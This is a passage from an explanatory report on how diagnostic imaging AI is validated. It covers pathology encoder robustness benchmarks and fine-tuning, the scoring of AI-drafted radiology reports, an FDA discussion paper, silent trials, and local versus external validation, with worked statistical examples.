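Even the best encoder's output reflected the hospital more than the diagnosis for some tiles. If these tiles came mostly from one kind of tumour, a good average would hide the encoder's poor performance on that tumour.

DINOv2-B had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders but was the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue, so a company should never choose an encoder on the index alone.

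CRoMa's advantage is that it scores every tile. It adds little for ranking encoders, since its ranking on Camelyon had a correlation of 0.95 with the index's ranking. A simple count of how often a tile's hospital can be predicted from its neighbours also ranked the encoders in nearly the same order.

### Whether a low index predicts errors

De Jong and colleagues examined cases where an encoder's neighbours led to the wrong cancer type. They included only two cancers with images from all five hospitals, so 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the same hospital as the test image by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from that hospital.

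This experiment links hospital information to actual mistakes, but its classifier gave each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. A trained network can learn to ignore some of the numbers in an embedding. De Jong and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which can do this, and found that it tended to fail on the same images, though some of those images may have been difficult for any method.

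Their results also show why an ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. With logistic regression, Phikon-v2 identified the cancer type more accurately than Virchow2 (83.0% against 78.6%), although its index was much lower. The training and test images came from the same five hospitals, so recognising the hospital could have helped, as could prior exposure to the TCGA slides in the test.

Grisi and colleagues tested the link more directly, using a method from PathoROB. They trained simple classifiers on frozen embeddings and gradually strengthened the connection between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, from none to complete. Encoders with a higher index lost less performance, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across the three collections. CRoMa's correlations were about as high, but they fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 at hospitals outside the training data.

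The index is therefore good at predicting which encoders will perform worse if the training data contain a hospital shortcut, but it cannot predict whether the data contain one. If a company's cancer and benign slides come in equal proportions from every hospital, its final network is unlikely to learn to use the hospital as a cue, even with a poor encoder.

Evidence from prostate slides is mixed. Grisi and colleagues compared four whole-slide encoders on 1,000 biopsies from two centres. Under the artificial shortcut, Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5% of its above-chance performance, TITAN 18.9%, PRISM 7.8% and MOOZY 6.5%. Only PRISM had a positive median CRoMa, yet MOOZY lost slightly less performance. With six cancer grades as the label and a larger set of biopsies, the median CRoMa was negative for all four encoders.

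Ebbert and Della Corte found a larger mismatch between robustness and accuracy in nine prostate slides. They measured how accurately seven encoders could grade tissue on a slide left out of training, and how often a probe could identify which slide a tile came from. The probe identified the slide most often with HistoEncoder (90.3%), which was trained on prostate tissue, but HistoEncoder also graded new slides most accurately (59.7%). With Virchow2, the probe identified the slide less often (81.0%), but grading accuracy tied for the lowest (47.2%). Nine slides from one hospital are too few to rank encoders, and differences between slides are not the same as differences between hospitals. The result still suggests that robustness should not be treated as a substitute for accuracy.

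None of these experiments measured missed diagnoses in patients, so an index of 0.5 can't be converted into an expected sensitivity. The prostate company can use the index to shortlist encoders and decide how carefully to balance its training data, but it then has to test the finished detector on slides from new hospitals. Case search is the exception, because retrieving a neighbour with the wrong disease is itself an error.

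It also matters to buyers that Aignostics helped build the PathoROB benchmark and uses it to demonstrate the robustness of its own foundation model, Atlas 2. Because the data and code are public, competitors can check the scores, but developers can also tune a model to do well on this particular test.

### Raising the index by fine-tuning

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes SPECTRA, a method for making an existing encoder less sensitive to scanner and stain. The researchers applied it to seven encoders: Phikon-v2, Midnight-12k, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, UNI2-h and OpenMidnight 1.1. They used the restained and rescanned tissue in PLISM, with five scanners and ten stains for training and two scanners and three stains held out for testing.

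At each training step, a program picks two combinations of scanner and stain and takes tiles from the same 900 places in both. For each tile from the first combination, the encoder has to find its partner among the 900 tiles from the second. All 900 candidates have the same scanner and stain, so these cannot reveal the right answer, and the encoder has to use the tissue. The training objective, InfoNCE, penalises an embedding that is not clearly closer to its partner than to the other candidates:

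Loss = −log [exp(s_partner / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ)]

Here s is the similarity between two embeddings, the sum covers all the candidates, and τ is a constant, set to 0.07, that magnifies small differences. Suppose there are three candidates. If the partner has a similarity of 0.8 and the others have 0.7 and 0.5, the fraction inside the brackets is 0.80 and the loss is 0.23. If training raises the partner's similarity to 0.9, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.06. SPECTRA also changes the weight of candidates from similar tissue, but this made little difference to the robustness index.

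| Test | Measure | Change across the seven encoders |
|---|---|---|
| PathoROB | Average robustness index | Up for all, by 0.048 to 0.366 |
| PLISM, new scanners | Tiles matched to their partner | From 75–98% to over 99% |
| PLISM, new stains | Tiles matched to their partner | From 56–83% to 88–93% |
| CPTAC | AUC on 38 slide-level tasks | Up for all, by 0.009 to 0.038 |
| HEST | Correlation between predicted and measured gene activity | Average up for all, by 0.002 to 0.017, but down in 21 of 63 single comparisons |
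| THUNDER, classifying tiles | F1 score of a simple probe | Up for six, down for one |
| THUNDER, outlining tissue | Overlap with the correct outline | No clear change |
| THUNDER, calibration | Gap between predicted and actual probabilities | Worse for four of seven |
| THUNDER, TCGA-uniform | Classification scores | Down in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5.0 points on average |

The PathoROB gain is the least independent of these results because the researchers used PathoROB to choose when to stop training. The PLISM test used new scanners and stains but the same pieces of tissue. The researchers did not use CPTAC or HEST for training or selection, so the results on those datasets are better evidence that the tuned encoders remain useful.

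The tuned encoders may have scored lower on TCGA-uniform because they stopped using hospital signatures that had raised their scores, or because they lost real information about the tissue. The improvement on CPTAC fits the first explanation better, but the tasks differ, and the researchers say their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, from the company Waiv, reports similar gains for ten encoders. Their average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, including at hospitals not involved in the fine-tuning. Calibration worsened for five of the ten, although the paper's claim of "no observed trade-off" holds for its overall scores. As of September 2026, the paper did not disclose the training method, so other researchers could not reproduce it.

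A company that replaces its encoder with a tuned version has to retrain its final network, set the threshold again and repeat its tests, because poorer calibration can push the scores of cancers below a fixed threshold.

### Why a drafted report is hard to score

Some newer systems draft a report on a radiograph for a radiologist to correct and sign. These drafts are harder to score than a cancer detector's answers, which can be counted as hits, misses and false alarms. Each statement in a draft can be right, wrong or vague, and the draft can also omit findings. Comparing its wording with a radiologist's report does not solve this problem.

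| | Text | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal. | 9 of 9 |
| Draft A | Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal. | 8 of 9 |
| Draft B | A little fluid around the left lung. The heart is not enlarged and neither lung has collapsed. | 2 of 9 |

A draft report can be worded almost identically to a correct one but put the fluid on the wrong side of the chest, which could lead a doctor to insert a needle on that side. Testers therefore have to compare findings instead of words, and they need rules for unclear cases. For example, they have to decide in advance whether a draft that doesn't mention a collapsed lung counts as reporting that there isn't one.

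A workable test starts with a fixed list of important findings. For each draft report, radiologists record whether each finding is described as present, absent or uncertain, and whether its location and size are correct. They do not know which scanner or system version was used. They also check every other statement, because a draft can include a false finding that is not on the list. The score should give more weight to a missed collapsed lung than to a missed old rib fracture.

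Many generative systems also select each word partly at random, so the same radiograph can produce different drafts. Suppose a tester generates five drafts for each of 100 radiographs that show a lung nodule. The nodule appears in all five drafts for 82 radiographs, in some for 12, and in none for six. If a set of drafts, one per radiograph, mentions 88 nodules on average, the sensitivity is 88%, but for 12 radiographs, whether the nodule is mentioned depends on which draft the radiologist receives. The developer should report the number of radiographs in each of the three groups.

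Repeated drafts also provide the baseline for a robustness test. The tester generates several drafts for the original radiograph and several for a version with lower contrast or from another machine, then counts the findings that change. Only changes beyond the ordinary variation between drafts for the same image count against robustness. Xian and colleagues' sample specification for MRI reports lists scanners and artefacts to cover, but it would need a scoring rule like this one to be usable.

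Testers may be unable to examine a generative model's embeddings. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models* instead tests how well models judge similarity, using sets of three images drawn from six slide collections. This method works on both encoders and models that generate text. Multimodal language models did better than specialised pathology encoders. But judging which tissues look alike is much easier than writing a correct report, so the result does not establish that such models can draft reports safely.

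### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that depend on generative AI. According to the National Law Review (2026), the agency suggests basing its level of scrutiny on how clinically important the output is and how independently the system works. A system whose drafts a radiologist must check would then face lighter requirements than one that sends reports straight to the patient's doctor.

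The paper proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training. The manufacturer would first run standard tests outside the clinic (benchmarking) and then confirm in real or simulated clinical use that the device works as intended. The FDA also asks how its expectations should apply when a manufacturer builds on a foundation model that another company controls, and whether monitoring after sale should cover that model too.

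The FDA document is not binding. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in a submission. The FDA is taking public comments until 19 October 2026.

It makes sense to benchmark report-drafting systems before studying them in the clinic. A manufacturer can run thousands of radiographs through a new version in a day, repeat each one several times and include rare findings that would hardly ever appear in a clinical study. The clinical study can then test whether radiologists correct the drafts, which a benchmark cannot do. A radiologist who would have seen a nodule unaided may miss it after reading a fluent draft that does not mention it. The study should therefore compare the reports radiologists sign with and without drafts, not just assess the drafts.

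The comparison with physicians is weaker on robustness. A trainee who reads one hospital's radiographs well will usually manage with another's, so an examination does not need to cover every machine. The pneumonia and bone-age experiments showed that the same cannot be assumed of software. A public benchmark could also end up in a foundation model's training data without the device manufacturer knowing. The proposal would be much stronger if it required part of the benchmark to stay secret and set a minimum result for each type of equipment.

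### Two chest-radiograph products

The tests a product needs depend on what it outputs, as two products from 2026 show. The FDA cleared the first, DeepHealth's Chest XRay, through the 510(k) route in September, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software uses a foundation model, but it only marks suspected findings in four categories, such as nodules and abnormalities around the lungs, so testers can measure sensitivity and false alarms for each category with the usual methods.

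The same foundation model already runs in DeepHealth's European product, which analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. If the company checks the results against confirmed diagnoses, it will have a large body of evidence on how the model performs across different equipment and patients. But a single weakness in the shared model could affect patients on both continents.

Aidoc's First Read is harder to test because it writes preliminary report text for chest radiographs. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes it as an extension of the company's CARE foundation model. Breakthrough designation gives a manufacturer closer contact with the FDA and priority in review. It does not authorise sale or mean that the agency has found the device safe and effective.

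Aidoc says its wider platform serves nearly 2,000 hospitals and has analysed more than 120 million cases. Those figures are weak evidence that First Read works well, because software that is good at flagging urgent scans may not be good at writing full reports. A hospital considering First Read should ask how often it misses or invents findings with each type of X-ray machine, how much its drafts vary when it reads the same image repeatedly, and what errors remained after radiologists signed the reports.

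## Acting on the results and testing again at the hospital

The hypothetical prostate detector missed 24 of 300 cancers on scanner C, so its lower confidence limit for sensitivity fell below the company's 90% minimum. The company can respond in several ways.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The company can obtain varied slides from scanner C | The new version may do worse elsewhere, so the company has to repeat every test |
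| Change the threshold for scanner C | The scanner shifts all scores in the same direction | A lower threshold usually causes more false alarms |
| Add a quality gate | The failures come from images that a filter can recognise, such as blurred ones | Staff have to rescan the rejected slides or read them unaided |
| Narrow the intended use | Users can identify the affected patients beforehand | Those patients get no benefit from the software |
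| Name the supported scanners | One machine causes the failures | Hospitals with scanner C cannot use the product |
| Stop | The failures are dangerous and nobody can predict or repair them | The company loses its investment |

Removing scanner C from the intended use is the quickest response, because the software stays the same and the results for scanners A and B remain valid. The restriction protects patients only if hospitals follow it. Allerton reports that many hospitals install AI tools without checking that anyone has validated the tools for their scanners. The company should therefore make the software read the scanner model from the image file and refuse slides from scanner C.

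Restrictions that a company proposes after seeing the errors deserve more suspicion. Suppose nine of the 24 missed cancers came from a laboratory that cuts thick sections, and the company excludes thick sections. The score rises, but excluding any group with many misses would raise it, whatever caused them. The company needs new slides, both thick and normal, to find out whether thickness was the cause.

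The choice between a new threshold and retraining depends on whether the detector still ranks slides correctly. If scanner C lowers every score by 0.1, lowering its threshold by 0.1 restores the old results. If it lowers the scores of some cancers below those of many benign slides, a threshold low enough to catch those cancers will also cause many more false alarms. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, expect a threshold change to compensate for moderate shifts, but say that substantial changes in how images are acquired may require retraining.

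Stopping is the right response if users cannot apply the restriction that would make the product safe. For example, the detector might miss cancers in men who have had hormone treatment, and laboratories might often not know which patients have had it.

### Why a repaired system needs new cases

Suppose the company's engineers study the 24 cancers missed on scanner C and retrain the detector. The new version finds 14 of them and all 276 that the old version found, so it scores 290 out of 300, with a lower confidence limit of 94.0%. On 300 new cancers from the same scanner, it finds 279, or 93.0%, with a lower limit of 89.5%, so it still fails.

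The first result was too high because the engineers had designed the repair around those slides. The old test set cannot show how much of the improvement applies to every slide from scanner C and how much applies only to the slides they had studied. Keeping the test slides out of training does not solve this problem if the team tries several repairs and keeps the one that scores best on them. The old slides are still useful as development data, and the company can repeat the test on them after each software change to check that the fault has not returned.

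*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that predicts from ultrasound images whether a child's swollen kidney is obstructed and will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset. When the team ran it on new patients without showing the doctors its results, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At its threshold, the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The team then repaired the model and collected new cases.

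The new patients were younger, and their obstructed kidneys were more often on the right, so the researchers gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. The AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, as the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before analysis, the AUC rose to 0.85.

They had found that fault by experimenting on the new patients' images, so 0.85 was not an independent result. They retrained the model with those images and collected a second set, on which the retrained model had an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. The second result is much better evidence that the repair worked, although it comes from the same hospital. Children with this condition typically return for scans every three to six months, so anyone who copies the design should check that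 no child appears in both sets.

### Checking the connections first

The same kind of fault can appear when a hospital installs the finished product. According to Albert, laboratories should validate AI tools rigorously even if the FDA has authorised them. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, describe how to do this in stages, modelled on the tests hospitals run when they install imaging equipment. Their article is a commentary and does not compare hospitals that followed the stages with those that did not.

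The vendor supplies a reference dataset, the results the software should give on it, and limits on how far the hospital's results may differ. Hospital staff run these images through the installed software. A result outside the limits points to a fault in the installation, since the vendor has already shown how the software performs on the same images. The staff then test the software on local cases and on new patients, before it can influence anyone's care. Mahmood and colleagues say that the software should meet preset limits in both of these later tests, and that the hospital may reject it if it fails.

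The software may work on the vendor's files but fail on the hospital's own, for example because the hospital's archive compresses images again. The hospital should therefore also send some of its own slides through the whole route, from the scanner to the archive, the software and the pathologist's screen, and check that each result appears with the right patient. When Kelly and colleagues prepared to run Google's mammography software in England, the national screening system could not automatically accept the software's results. Eight of the nine screening services they interviewed still used paper to direct the reading of mammograms.

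Silberman and colleagues, writing for the Digital Pathology Association, recommend that laboratories validate the scanner and the algorithm separately. Silberman explained why in his interview with Allerton. The scanner affects what pathologists see as well as what the software receives, and the College of American Pathologists already recommends validating it independently of how people will use the images. The two tests also need different skills. A scanner test covers colour, focus, resolution and compression, while an algorithm test compares results with a reference diagnosis. Separate tests also help to locate faults. If the colour is wrong, the laboratory can recalibrate the scanner before looking for a problem in the algorithm.

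These are good reasons for two tests, but passing both does not prove that the combination works. An algorithm that does well on the vendor's images may still fail on images from a particular scanner, even if pathologists read those images easily. To reduce this risk, the association recommends concordance studies, which check whether an algorithm gives the same results on different scanners. Silberman also recommends minimum standards for sample quality and checks on the whole process.

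### Choosing local cases

The local cases should be recent, because equipment changes. Kelly and colleagues used mammograms from around 2016 to set the threshold for software they ran in 2023 and 2024. In the older data, the software flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. The model name may not be enough to identify such differences. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the United Kingdom and found a range of processing versions, settings and dose levels. This variation is a reason for hospitals to test on images from their own machines, although the audit did not measure how it affects AI.

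For the prostate detector, a hospital could take its latest 500 consecutive biopsy slides, of which about 50 would contain cancer if prevalence is 10%. It should then add a separate group of difficult cases, since those 50 will include few rare cancers.

Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, in *The Challenge Dataset*, tried this approach with 410 chest radiographs at a community hospital system in Ontario. They chose 250 at random and added 160 that were of poor quality, showed unusual or critical findings, or could expose shortcuts and other weaknesses. The set was about 1% of the size of the site's yearly caseload. The four classifiers they tested had 20.7% lower sensitivity and 10.5% lower specificity than the developers had reported. For critical findings, sensitivity was 43.4% lower. A radiologist reviewed the errors, which included a missed case of air that had leaked into the centre of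 the chest.

The set contained so many difficult images that its overall result may exaggerate the loss on ordinary patients. The figure for critical findings is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 27.4% to 59.8%. Even 27.4% would be a good reason to investigate further before installing the software.

### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the software analyses new patients' images as they arrive, but their clinicians do not see its results. Kelly and colleagues ran one at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services and analysed 9,266 cases. The software was meant to act as an independent reader, deciding which women to recall for further tests.

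After about two weeks, it was flagging far more women than the radiologists and other staff who read the mammograms first:

| | Software, original threshold | First human reader | Software, new threshold | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers raised the threshold at both services, aiming to keep the software within two percentage points of the first reader. Service 1 met that target, but service 2 was still 5.3 points above it. Local testing therefore changed the product's settings before the product could affect patients. Most of the software's developers worked for Google, which had little to gain from publishing this problem.

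The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the earlier study and the silent trial, so comparing AUCs would not have shown that the threshold was wrong. The trial provided much less evidence about whether the new threshold missed more cancers, because it included only 73 women with cancer, split between the two thresholds. False alarms are easier to measure quickly because nearly everyone screened is cancer-free.

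A hospital also needs to count cancers the same way as the study it compares its results with. In their earlier study, Kelly and colleagues found that the software's sensitivity was 54.1% when they included cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram, but 91.3% when they counted only those found at screening. A short silent trial can measure only sensitivity for cancers found at screening, so a hospital that compared its result with the 54.1% could mistake poor software for excellent software.

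Other hospitals use silent trials to prepare for installation. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trust that used one to choose settings for its software and prepare the safety documents. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of these trials published from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines, and researchers varied widely in how they described and justified the trials.

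A silent trial cannot test how clinicians respond to the software. The hospital can observe this only once clinicians start to see the software's results, preferably in a supervised trial with a second check.

### Comparing results and reviewing disagreements

The hospital should next compare results by scanner and patient group, though it will rarely have enough cancer cases to measure small differences. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. In breast screening, that means 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group. Their silent trial was too small for a conclusive analysis of fairness.

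Some comparisons don't require a diagnosis. If the prostate detector flags 14% of slides on one of the hospital's scanners and 25% on the other, staff should investigate unless the second scanner receives a larger share of suspicious biopsies. They can also compare the share of slides rejected on each scanner, and rescan some slides on both.

Pathologists then review each slide on which the software and the original diagnosis disagree, and will sometimes find that the original diagnosis was wrong. But if they review only these slides, the software will look better than it is. Suppose the two disagree on 30 of 500 slides, and the reviewers side with the software on six. The software's apparent errors fall from 30 to 24. If the software and the original diagnosis were wrong in the same way on another six slides, the software still made 30 errors, but nobody reviewed those six slides. The hospital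 can estimate the number of shared errors by also reviewing a random sample of slides on which the two agreed.

The review should look for patterns in the errors as well as count them. Mahmood and colleagues cite a test by Voter and colleagues in which a commercial tool was less accurate than expected on a hospital's own cases, and some of the errors remained unexplained. An unexplained miss is harder to manage than one caused by a tissue fold, because the hospital cannot warn staff when to expect another.

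The hospital can then accept the product, accept it for one scanner, ask the vendor to change a setting, or reject it. If the threshold changes, the hospital has to test again on new cases, as the developer does after a repair. If the hospital uses a system that the FDA has not authorised, the College of American Pathologists' *How to validate AI algorithms in anatomic pathology* advises it to mention the system in the pathology report. Mahmood and colleagues want hospitals to keep the acceptance test results as a baseline for later monitoring.

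### What 50 cancers can show

If the detector finds 45 of the hospital's 50 cancers, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. That range includes the manufacturer's reported sensitivity of 95%, but it also includes 80%, at which the software would miss four times as many cancers as at 95%.

A pass is therefore weak evidence that the software works as well at this hospital as elsewhere. If its true sensitivity there were 85%, it would still find at least 45 of 50 cancers about 22% of the time. Sanayei and colleagues calculated that a hospital expecting a sensitivity of 95% needs 37 diseased cases to show that sensitivity is above 80%, 68 to show that it is above 85%, and 203 to show that it is above 90%. Even with that many cases, software with a true sensitivity of 95% has about a one-in-five chance of failing the test.

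The same 500 slides give a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate. If the software flags 23 of the 450 benign slides, the rate is 5.1%, with an interval from 3.4% to 7.6%.

Gross failures show up even in a small sample. If the software found only 25 of the 50 cancers, the interval would run from 37% to 63%, and no reasonable hospital would go ahead. A wrong setting or file format that affects every slide should be obvious within the first few. An intermittent fault is easier to miss. If it affects one slide in 20, a check of 50 slides has an 8% chance of including no affected slides.

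The test is too small to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity or poor performance on a rare type of cancer, so the hospital has to rely mainly on larger studies at other sites for these. The test also cannot cover equipment that the hospital has not yet bought.

### How far performance falls at new sites

The figures on 86 radiology algorithms given at the start come from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), a review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng. The researchers also looked for study features that might explain why some algorithms lost more accuracy than others, and found none. A hospital therefore cannot judge from a description of the development study whether a product will lose 0.1 or more, as 24% of the algorithms did.

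Another systematic review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found less severe declines. In 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance was 6% lower on average at outside institutions, and in 78% of them the fall was no more than 10%. But the results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall, so a hospital can't assume that the product it buys will perform close to the average.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six recent studies that met its criteria, and all six reported lower performance on outside data. In one, specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so the share of healthy patients with a false alarm rose from 6% to 30%. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested several models on two outside collections of mammograms, and AUC fell by 0.12 on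 average.

Pathology has less systematic evidence. Arun and colleagues found that average AUCs for software that distinguishes types of lung cancer ranged from 0.746 to 0.999 on outside data. *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes a study by Jarkman and colleagues of software that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. Its developers had trained it on slides from several hospitals, but it was still notably less accurate in a new diagnostic setting.

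These studies may understate the problem, because developers have little reason to publish a poor result from an outside hospital. They may also overstate it for products on sale, since many of the algorithms were research models that no regulator had examined. Some of the fall in performance is also only apparent, because when leakage inflated the original result, the software never performed that well anywhere.

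### Whether local tests should replace external ones

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued that external validation is the wrong test to rely on. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and one or two datasets cannot represent every hospital that may buy the product. Patients and equipment also change over time. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its results, which differs between hospitals.

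They want each hospital to test the model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. The hospital would start with historical data, run the model silently, and use the data it collects to adjust the model to local conditions. Similarly, software companies already monitor their models in use and retrain them when performance falls. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues also argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that good results in one external study are not enough, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time.

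The case for replacing external validation is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital works. Youssef and colleagues say they would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. A cancer detector is different, because a malignant prostate gland should be recognisable in all three cities. Differences in staining and scanning can still make the detector fail, but the manufacturer can aim for software that tolerates them and use external tests to check whether it does.

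Adjusting the model at every hospital also creates a testing problem. If 300 hospitals retrain the prostate detector, there will be 300 versions, and the manufacturer's study will have tested none of them. Each hospital will need one set of cancers to adjust its version and another to test it. Changing only the threshold is easier to check, but it still requires new cases.

Later publications defend external validation, though they do not answer Youssef and colleagues point by point. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool used outside the place where it was developed, but accepts that researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *TRIAGE* treats it as a primary safety requirement for diagnostic AI, because good results at several institutions make it less likely that the model depends on one hospital's scanners or habits. This is a persuasive reason to require external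 validation before a product is sold. Without it, the first hospitals to install the product would have to discover faults that the manufacturer could have found earlier.

Cost is the other serious objection. Sanayei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that most hospitals probably lack the staff and money to assemble a large local dataset. Such a hospital has to trust the vendor's data, skip the local test or do without AI. Even with enough money, a hospital that diagnoses 60 prostate cancers a year would need more than three years to collect 203, and by then it might have a new scanner or a new version of the software.

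Small hospitals could share the work through a testing service that provides the software, statisticians and expert readers. There is little published evidence on how well this would work. In one early example, Ardestani, Li and colleagues (2022) validated a COVID-19 model on a platform run by the American College of Radiology (*External COVID-19 Deep Learning Model Validation on ACR AI-LAB*).

A shared service would have to report each hospital's results separately. Suppose ten hospitals contribute 20 cancers each, and the detector finds 19 of 20 at nine of them but only 12 at the tenth. The combined sensitivity is 91.5%, which looks acceptable, but the tenth hospital's is only 60%. Its confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 78%, but low enough to stop the installation there. The service must also test the software on images that each hospital has made with its own stain and scanner. Testing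 on a central collection would be another external validation and would miss the tenth hospital's problem.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the tests to where a model will be used. A hospital that builds a model only for itself can rely mainly on local and silent testing, but a model meant for many institutions also needs external validation. For commercial diagnostic software, combining external validation with local testing is more convincing than replacing one with the other, because the manufacturer can collect the hundreds of cancers needed to measure sensitivity across laboratories, and each hospital can use its smaller sample to check that its own installation is not failing badly.
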